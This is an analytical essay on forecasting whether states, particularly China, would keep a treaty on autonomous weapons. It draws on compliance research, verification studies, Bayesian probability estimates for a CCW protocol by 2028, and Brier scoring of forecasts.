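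The strongest comparison of two kinds of rule comes from oil tankers. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which made much of the discharge unnecessary. The new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but compliance was almost perfect. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who studied the case, stressed that the equipment was easy to see. Downs and colleagues emphasise the penalty in the version of their article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). A port could detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

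The states, the ships and the problem were the same under both rules, which makes this comparison more persuasive than most. It does not separate the effect of visibility from that of punishment, because both improved together. By analogy, states would keep a rule requiring every autonomous weapon to carry a recorder or an off switch more reliably than a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment. But no foreign port can detain a drone, and an army can remove a recorder in wartime, so only part of what worked for tankers would work for autonomous weapons.

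### Restraint in war

Promises about AI weapons will matter most in war, when the incentives to break them are greatest. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, compared the conduct of warring states on a range of issues covered by the laws of war. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both sides had ratified, each responded in kind more consistently to the other's restraint or violations.

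If the finding applies to AI weapons, Chinese or Russian ratification of a protocol would by itself be weak evidence of how their forces would fight, and American ratification would be stronger evidence. A democracy's reluctance to ratify may partly reflect how seriously it takes the obligation, so reluctance is poor evidence of a plan to cheat. Because restraint depends on the opponent, a forecast of one state's conduct has to specify the enemy and whether that enemy has also joined.

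In his later book, *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow studies the laws of war across the twentieth century. He finds that compliance was worse where individual soldiers had more scope to commit violations, and that violations tended to come early in a war. Any guard can mistreat a prisoner, but an army needs orders from the top to start using gas. Autonomous weapons could resemble either case. If only a senior commander can release a drone from human supervision, the rule should be easier to keep. If a crew can do it by changing a setting, as with the Ukrainian quadcopters tested in 2024, a government might sincerely accept a rule that its units then break. A position that specifies who may authorise autonomous attacks is therefore more informative than one that only promises human control.

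The book also examines prisoners of war in the two world wars, where one obstacle was that the sides lacked a clear idea of what restraint meant. This supports the concern about vague wording, although the finding covers only two wars and one issue. All such research relies on accounts of wartime conduct, which are often incomplete and written by one of the sides.

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997, also reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg) examines why states kept some rules and broke others in the Second World War. Legro compared submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas, judging how specific, long-standing and widely accepted the rule was in each case. He then compared these ratings with the culture of the armed services, meaning their settled beliefs about how to win wars.

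The strength of a rule was a poor guide to whether states kept it in the Second World War. A 1936 protocol, accepted by the main naval powers, required submarine crews to bring a merchant ship's people to safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned the restriction within months of the war's start, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on the day of Pearl Harbor. The rule against gas was no more robust, yet the European armies did not use gas on the battlefield against each other. Military culture fit the pattern better. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, while the armies disliked gas and had not built their plans around it.

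The study covers one war and a few states, and a researcher who already knows how each service behaved may find it easier to see a matching culture. Fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint on gas. Still, this is the only study here that compares the influence of a rule with that of the organisation that has to keep it. Its findings mean that field manuals, promotion patterns and exercises may predict compliance better than the wording of the treaty. On this evidence, the planned American command for autonomous weapons is a warning sign, because a headquarters whose purpose is to use a weapon will develop beliefs about how to win with it. Kania's view that the Chinese army distrusts delegation suggests more restraint there, but it concerns delegation to people, and commanders who distrust junior officers might trust a machine that does exactly what they programmed.

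### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections often cannot tell honest states from cheats. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. For many weapons no arrangement meets both conditions, and states then arm even though both would be better off with a deal. Their evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arms spending in the past two centuries. The theory explains why agreements are missing, but not which signatories keep the ones that exist.

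The trade-off between verification and security looks severe for AI weapons. An inspector who could read a drone's targeting software well enough to confirm that it waits for human approval might also learn how to deceive it, so even an honest government has reason to refuse inspection.

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, extends the argument to technology with both civilian and military uses. It argues that the prospects for agreement depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish the two uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access to find a violation when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Agreement is least likely when both conditions hold. Vaynman and Volpe's data on modern weapons technologies support this, although the data depend on judgments about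 how to classify each technology. AI seems to meet both conditions. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike, for instance, ran on an ordinary commercial chip.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate are subject to no oversight. A proposal on AI weapons that omits inspectors is therefore not unusual, and readers can infer little about its sponsor from the omission.

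In another analysis, the Alva Myrdal Centre found that tougher inspection does not reduce the number of states that join an arms control treaty. Selection affects this result too. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that where inspections would have driven away the main powers, negotiators dropped the inspections or never reached a treaty, so those cases are not in the data. The finding therefore does not show that negotiators can demand inspections without driving states away.

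Offers of inspection can also differ widely in what they commit a state to. The Alva Myrdal Centre compared 31 agreements by how many inspection methods each provides, how much access inspectors get, whether inspectors come from an independent body, and whether visits are automatic or only on request. Visits on request may never happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but that none has taken place. A state that accepts only inspections on request is therefore giving up less than it seems to.

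Domestic politics may matter as much as the treaty's design. The centre's June analysis concludes that the main constraint is whether anyone at home will pay to keep an agreement. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises a book with a related argument, that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. The resulting deals can have either very light monitoring or intensive verification. If so, a change of leader in Moscow, Beijing or Washington is a reason to reconsider a forecast, because agreement could become more or less likely. An older finding, also in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, is that military alliances between democracies have lasted longer than other alliances, despite frequent changes of government.

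### What research on AI agreements has covered

Research on AI agreements has mostly focused on how to design and verify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with rules for large-scale AI development and deployment, which depend on big data centres. Its methods would help little with a small drone that carries its own chip. Computer proofs that a model produced a given output, without revealing the model, might one day ease the problem of secrecy, but they are slow. One method the paper cites took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. A drone uses a much smaller model, and an investigator could wait for a proof, but someone would still have to show that the tested model was the one in the weapon.

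*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that draw on treaties such as INF and START. Because software is hard to verify, many of the proposals would limit specific, well-defined capabilities, or rely on transparency and shared norms. These lessons are reasonable, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether states keep such limits on AI.

### Ranking the features by strength of evidence

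The ranking below is a judgment. It gives most weight to studies that accounted for selection effects, compared similar cases, and concerned weapons or war. No study meets all three standards.

| Feature | Best comparative evidence | Strength as a predictor of compliance | Nearest evidence on AI weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires little change from what the state already does | IMF members; Cold War arms treaties | Strong, but only for keeping the letter of the rule | China's five traits fit the pattern; no test |
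| Others can see a breach and punish it | Oil tankers before and after 1978 | Fairly strong, but from outside arms control | None |
| A democracy has ratified, and so has its enemy | Wars of the twentieth century | Moderate | None, as there is no treaty to ratify |
| The wording is firm | Human rights institutions in 107 countries | Moderate; careful design, distant subject | None |
| The armed forces do not see the weapon as central | Second World War | Moderate to weak; few cases | Doctrine and budgets, without a rule to test them against |
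| The state accepts inspection | Three arms races; data on weapons technologies | Weak; explains missing treaties better than broken ones | None |
| The state signs, whatever its earlier conduct | IMF members; Non-Proliferation Treaty | Disputed | Endorsements of voluntary declarations |
| The state's own position was clear before the talks | No study | Unknown | Individual cases only |

The last row is the most awkward for an analyst of national positions. All of these studies begin with an agreement, its wording or the conduct of its parties. None records both how vaguely each government spoke during the negotiations and what it did afterward. The belief that a vague negotiator will be an unreliable partner therefore rests on theory and on single cases such as the SS-19.

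The top row needs care for the opposite reason. Its predictor has the strongest support, but a ban on weapons that nobody wants meets it most easily.

No one has tested any row on AI weapons, but researchers could start with the wording by recording which measures in the expert group's September 2026 report governments write into their own military policies, and whether they adopt the firmer measures more often. However, delegations that disliked a measure had already cut or softened it, so the comparison would have the problem that the Paris Principles avoid. The American declaration of 2023 may be a better subject. The United States wrote most of the text before other states joined, so the objections of the governments that later endorsed it had less influence on its ten measures.

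## Turning the reading into a forecast

In March 2026 Gerald Mako wrote for the Lieber Institute that he saw no reason to expect Beijing's stance to "markedly change soon". It is hard to judge whether he was right, because he did not specify what would count as a marked change or when "soon" ends. China kept its five traits and asked for a narrower text in August, which seems to support him, but it also accepted paragraph 25 in September, which a critic could call a marked change. "China will not submit a paper that drops any of its five traits before 31 December 2026" is much the same prediction, and anyone can check it in the UN's document library.

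A forecast also needs a numerical probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, a senior colleague, asked what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

### Writing a question that somebody can settle

Nobody can score a forecast of whether the talks will "make progress." Switzerland and the ICRC (2026), for example, judged the November 2026 decision very differently. A usable question names the act, the state, the deadline, the source that will settle it and whose reading of the text counts. The table does this for three forecasts, using China as the case.

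| | Breach | Restraint | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A ban on using weapons with all five traits binds China | The same, and China's army finds autonomous attacks on people useful | None |
| Act | Uses a banned weapon in an armed conflict | Does not issue to its units a weapon that picks and attacks people without anyone approving the target | Adopt a protocol with binding rules on autonomous weapons |
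| State | China | China | The CCW parties |
| Deadline | Five years after the ban takes effect | Five years after the ban takes effect | 31 December 2028 |
| Source | A published UN investigation | Two research institutes in different countries, named beforehand | Final report of the parties' 2028 meeting |
| Whose reading | China's | That of the states that wanted a wider ban | That of the adopted text |

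A forecast's deadline can make its outcome hard to settle. The November conference was due to end on a Friday and ran past midnight. 日本時事新聞 dates the decision to 20 November, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) dates it to the Saturday. If a forecast had closed on 20 November, people could have disputed whether the decision came in time. A margin of a few days would have avoided this.

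Finding a source that can settle a question is also harder than it looks. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected to its agenda, and press accounts differ. Løvold attributes the last night's objections to Russia, JURIST blames the United States and Russia, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. So "Will Russia block the mandate?" has no official answer. An analyst can instead ask what text the parties will adopt, or agree beforehand which reporter's account counts. The question should also specify the final version of a document, because the parties amended this one orally before adopting it.

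The choice of reading can reverse the forecast. In 2022, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* described China's five traits as a package, so that a weapon would need all five to be banned. If China's ban became law on those terms, an anti-radar munition that nobody can recall would be lawful. But a government that read "not limited to" in the Chinese paper as allowing a ban on weapons with fewer traits would call using that munition a breach.

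### Why China would almost certainly obey

A ban on use can only be broken in an armed conflict. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China fights one within the five years, and a 1 per cent chance that it would then use a weapon with all five traits. The chance of a breach is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent. If the second figure were 10 per cent, the chance of a breach would still be only 2 per cent. American intelligence agencies use "almost certain" for probabilities of 95 to 99 per cent, so on either estimate it is at least "almost certain" that China will not break the ban in that period.

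China's assurances add very little to this. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) declared in October that China strictly fulfils its obligations under the convention, and China's *Working paper* (2025) repeated the claim to the CCW parties two weeks later. Nearly every party would say the same, whether or not it had complied. The forecast is high because China's army would lose nothing under the ban.

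The number also partly reflects poor detection, because the question depends on a published investigation and a breach that nobody uncovers counts as compliance. If investigators would find half of all breaches, the chance of a confirmed breach is half the chance of an actual one. The analyst should state whether the number describes confirmed or actual breaches, especially to a minister who may repeat it as proof of good faith.

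### Why it might not hold back

Restraint would be much less certain here, because the army would be giving up something it wants. Suppose Chinese commanders want a swarm that searches for enemy soldiers and attacks them without anyone approving the targets. The ban does not apply if operators can recall the swarm. Even if the swarm had all five traits, China could leave the protocol in peacetime. The ban would do little to stop the commanders, so restraint would depend on other things, such as the army's distrust of machines or its fear that a rival would respond in kind.

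The figures in the next calculation are illustrative. It starts with a 30 per cent chance that a state holds back from a weapon its army finds useful, which may be generous given how earlier bans fared once the weapons they covered became valuable. Three pieces of evidence then lower that estimate. Each has a likelihood ratio, defined here as the probability of the evidence if the state would hold back divided by its probability if it would not.

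| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of restraint | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| It proposes a narrow definition | 0.9 | 0.39 | 28% |
| It refuses verification | 0.6 | 0.23 | 19% |
| It has an active programme | 0.5 | 0.12 | 10% |

The starting odds are 0.30 divided by 0.70. The analyst multiplies them by each ratio, then divides the resulting odds by one plus those odds to get a probability. The programme changes the forecast most. The narrow definition hardly changes it, because states that would hold back also propose narrow bans.

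This calculation is valid only if each ratio adds new information; otherwise it counts the same evidence twice. For example, a state with a secret swarm programme will turn inspectors away to protect it. Once the analyst knows about the programme, the refusal may add nothing, because a state that would hold back would refuse just as often as one that would not. The ratio for the refusal is then 1, and the forecast becomes 0.43 × 0.9 × 0.5, or odds of 0.19, which is about 16 per cent.

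The right figure may lie in between. If 72 per cent of the restrained states with a programme would refuse inspection, and 90 per cent of the others, the ratio is 0.8 and the forecast is 13 per cent. To choose among these figures, an analyst can check whether the state also refuses inspection where it has nothing to protect. A commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* argues that military AI is so sensitive that any rule would be extremely hard to verify. If that is right, nearly every state would refuse inspection, so a refusal is weak evidence. China has not refused outright. Its 2022 paper proposes no inspections and leaves "specific measures and implementation mechanism" to each country, so a ratio of 0.6 may be too low.

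The starting estimate affects the forecast as much as the double counting does. Applying all three ratios to a starting estimate of 15 per cent gives 5 per cent, while applying them to 50 per cent gives 21 per cent. A fair summary would be "probably between 5 and 20 per cent, with a best guess of 10 to 16", alongside the starting estimate used.

The forecasts of breach and restraint may never be scored, because the ban may never become law. An analyst should pair them with questions that will close soon, such as whether China will submit, by 31 December 2027, wording that would ban a weapon lacking at least one of the five traits. The probability seems to be about five per cent. If China does so, that would be a good reason to raise the starting estimate for restraint.

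### A binding protocol by the end of 2028

The base rate for new protocols is low. The convention opened in 1980 with three protocols, and in the 46 years since, the parties have added two, on blinding lasers in 1995 and on explosive remnants of war in 2003. That is about 4 per cent a year, or 8 to 9 per cent over two years. The rate would be higher if one counted only the years in which an expert group was working on a text, but such talks have also collapsed, on anti-vehicle mines in 2006 and on cluster munitions in 2011.

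The case for a lower figure is that three things have to happen in order. The group has to agree on a text, it has to recommend by consensus that the text be binding, and the parties have to adopt it in the same year. If the chances are 60, 8 and 60 per cent, multiplying them gives just under 3 per cent.

The 8 per cent comes from the number of governments that could object. Russia, the United States, Israel and Türkiye have all opposed binding rules. If each had an even chance of giving way and decided independently, the chance of all four giving way would be about 6 per cent. The smaller ones might follow Washington, which makes joint agreement a little more likely. An even chance for each is already optimistic, since the mandate the United States proposed would have run until the 2031 review conference.

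States other than the great powers can also stop a protocol. In 2011 about fifty states rejected a cluster munitions draft that the United States, Russia and China supported, because it was weaker than the treaty many of them had already made outside the convention. Supporters of a strong ban could likewise reject a weak protocol in 2028. But the United States dropped its opposition to a laser protocol only six weeks before the parties adopted it, so it would be wrong to put the probability of adoption at zero.

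The next table lists events that should change the 3 per cent. The revised figures are judgments.

| When | Event | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 March 2027, expert group | Russia negotiates over a draft that contains prohibitions | 5% |
| 30 August–3 September 2027, expert group | The draft has clauses on ratification and entry into force, which only a treaty needs | 8% |
| 10–12 November 2027, parties' meeting | The parties change "elaborate" to "negotiate" | 10% |
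| Any time | Washington or Moscow says it would accept binding rules | 12% |
| Any time | China says the conditions for a binding text are mature | 4% |
| Any time | Supporters of a treaty open talks outside the CCW | 2% |

Among the encouraging events, a change of mind by China would move the forecast least, because China is not the main obstacle. China is also still waiting for consensus on the scope of regulation. The table leaves out the American election of November 2028 because a new president would take office in January 2029, after the forecast closes.

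Some governments may leave the CCW. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. This forecast would resolve as "no" if states made a treaty outside the convention, so forecasting binding rules in general requires a separate question.

### Scoring the forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of marking weather forecasts that works for treaties too. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. (Brier's original version added up both outcomes, which doubles these numbers, so scores from different studies may not match.)

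The November conference, for example, settled whether the parties would adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported on 30 October that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had drafted such a mandate. The day before, 163 states had voted for the UN resolution. An analyst impressed by this news might have put the chance of adoption at 70 per cent, while another, thinking of the consensus rule, might have said 20.

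| Forecast | Score, since the answer was no | Score if the answer had been yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 45%, the average of the two | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, 0.10 by saying zero to sound decisive, and 0.13 by saying 30 per cent to be safe. The average of the two analysts' forecasts scored 0.20, better than the 0.27 they earned on average. With this kind of score, the average forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average.

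A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, particularly for unlikely events. If no protocol appears by the end of 2028, an analyst who said 3 per cent will score 0.0009 and one who said 10 per cent will score 0.01, so their scores will be almost the same. Easy questions also inflate scores, since anyone can earn a nearly perfect one by predicting that China will obey a ban on weapons it does not have. Scores are therefore most informative when they cover many questions and are compared with a benchmark such as the base rate.

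The largest body of evidence on how to forecast world politics comes from a tournament that the American intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer hundreds of questions. Training that took less than an hour, much of it about starting from base rates, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. People in teams did better than people working alone. The best forecasters revised often and in small steps, such as the move from 30 to 28 per cent that a likelihood ratio of 0.9 produces. Averaging many forecasts and then pushing the average somewhat away from 50 per cent did better still, because each person tends to hold only part of the information.

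The results suggest that several analysts should write down their estimates before discussing them, and that one of them should be an expert in weapons rather than diplomacy. This evidence is limited, though, because most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts predicting several years ahead struggled to beat simple rules such as assuming no change. The protocol forecast covers a period between those two, while the breach and restraint forecasts look much further ahead than anyone has tested.

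### Common errors

Analysts who mistake consensus for agreement write sentences such as "128 states agreed that". The GGE on LAWS draft text included the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so even a paragraph without brackets had not yet reached consensus. The final result also reflected less agreement than the word "consensus" suggests. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC noted that the expert group could not agree on what to prohibit and largely restated general principles. Analysts can check their reading by replacing "agreed" with "did not object" and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

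A forecaster who reads every vague phrase as deceit gives each unclear statement by a rival a likelihood ratio below 1. If no clear statement ever gets a ratio above 1, the forecast can only fall. One way to check for this bias is to consider how the same phrase would be read if it came from a friendly government. China speaks of "appropriate" human involvement, and the American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". A forecaster who treats the Chinese word as a trick and the American one as sensible flexibility is judging the speaker instead of the wording.

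Phrases like "no sensible government would" often hide an assumption that the other side thinks as we do. In September 1962 American analysts judged that putting missiles in Cuba that could hit the United States would not fit Soviet practice, but Soviet ships had already delivered the first of them. The breach forecast above similarly assumes that no army wants a weapon nobody can stop. Yet the Chinese delegates quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* expected weapons with no human oversight to become real soon. If they meant it, the 1 per cent forecast needs a supporting argument from somebody who knows the Chinese army.

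Trusting one translation is the easiest of these mistakes to catch, because the analyst's notes quote a key term in a single language. China's English paper of August 2022 calls the fourth trait "indiscriminate killing", but Mako, writing about the same paper, calls it "indiscriminate effects", as does the study that *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes. "Indiscriminate effects" is also a phrase in the convention's full title, and could cover a weapon whose harm spreads beyond a properly chosen target. A ban with that wording would cover more weapons, which would raise the chance of a breach. The definition that follows is nearly the same in both versions, so the difference is smaller than it looks, but only the Chinese text can settle it. Comparing English versions is not enough, because the one China (2022) posted in July has a passage on the two categories that matches the August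 paper down to the misprint "Parities" for "Parties".

Japanese readers face a similar problem with the November decision. 日本時事新聞 uses 文書 ("document") for both the voluntary text the United States proposed and the "instrument" the parties adopted. An English translation of the article would suggest that the parties had accepted the American wording.
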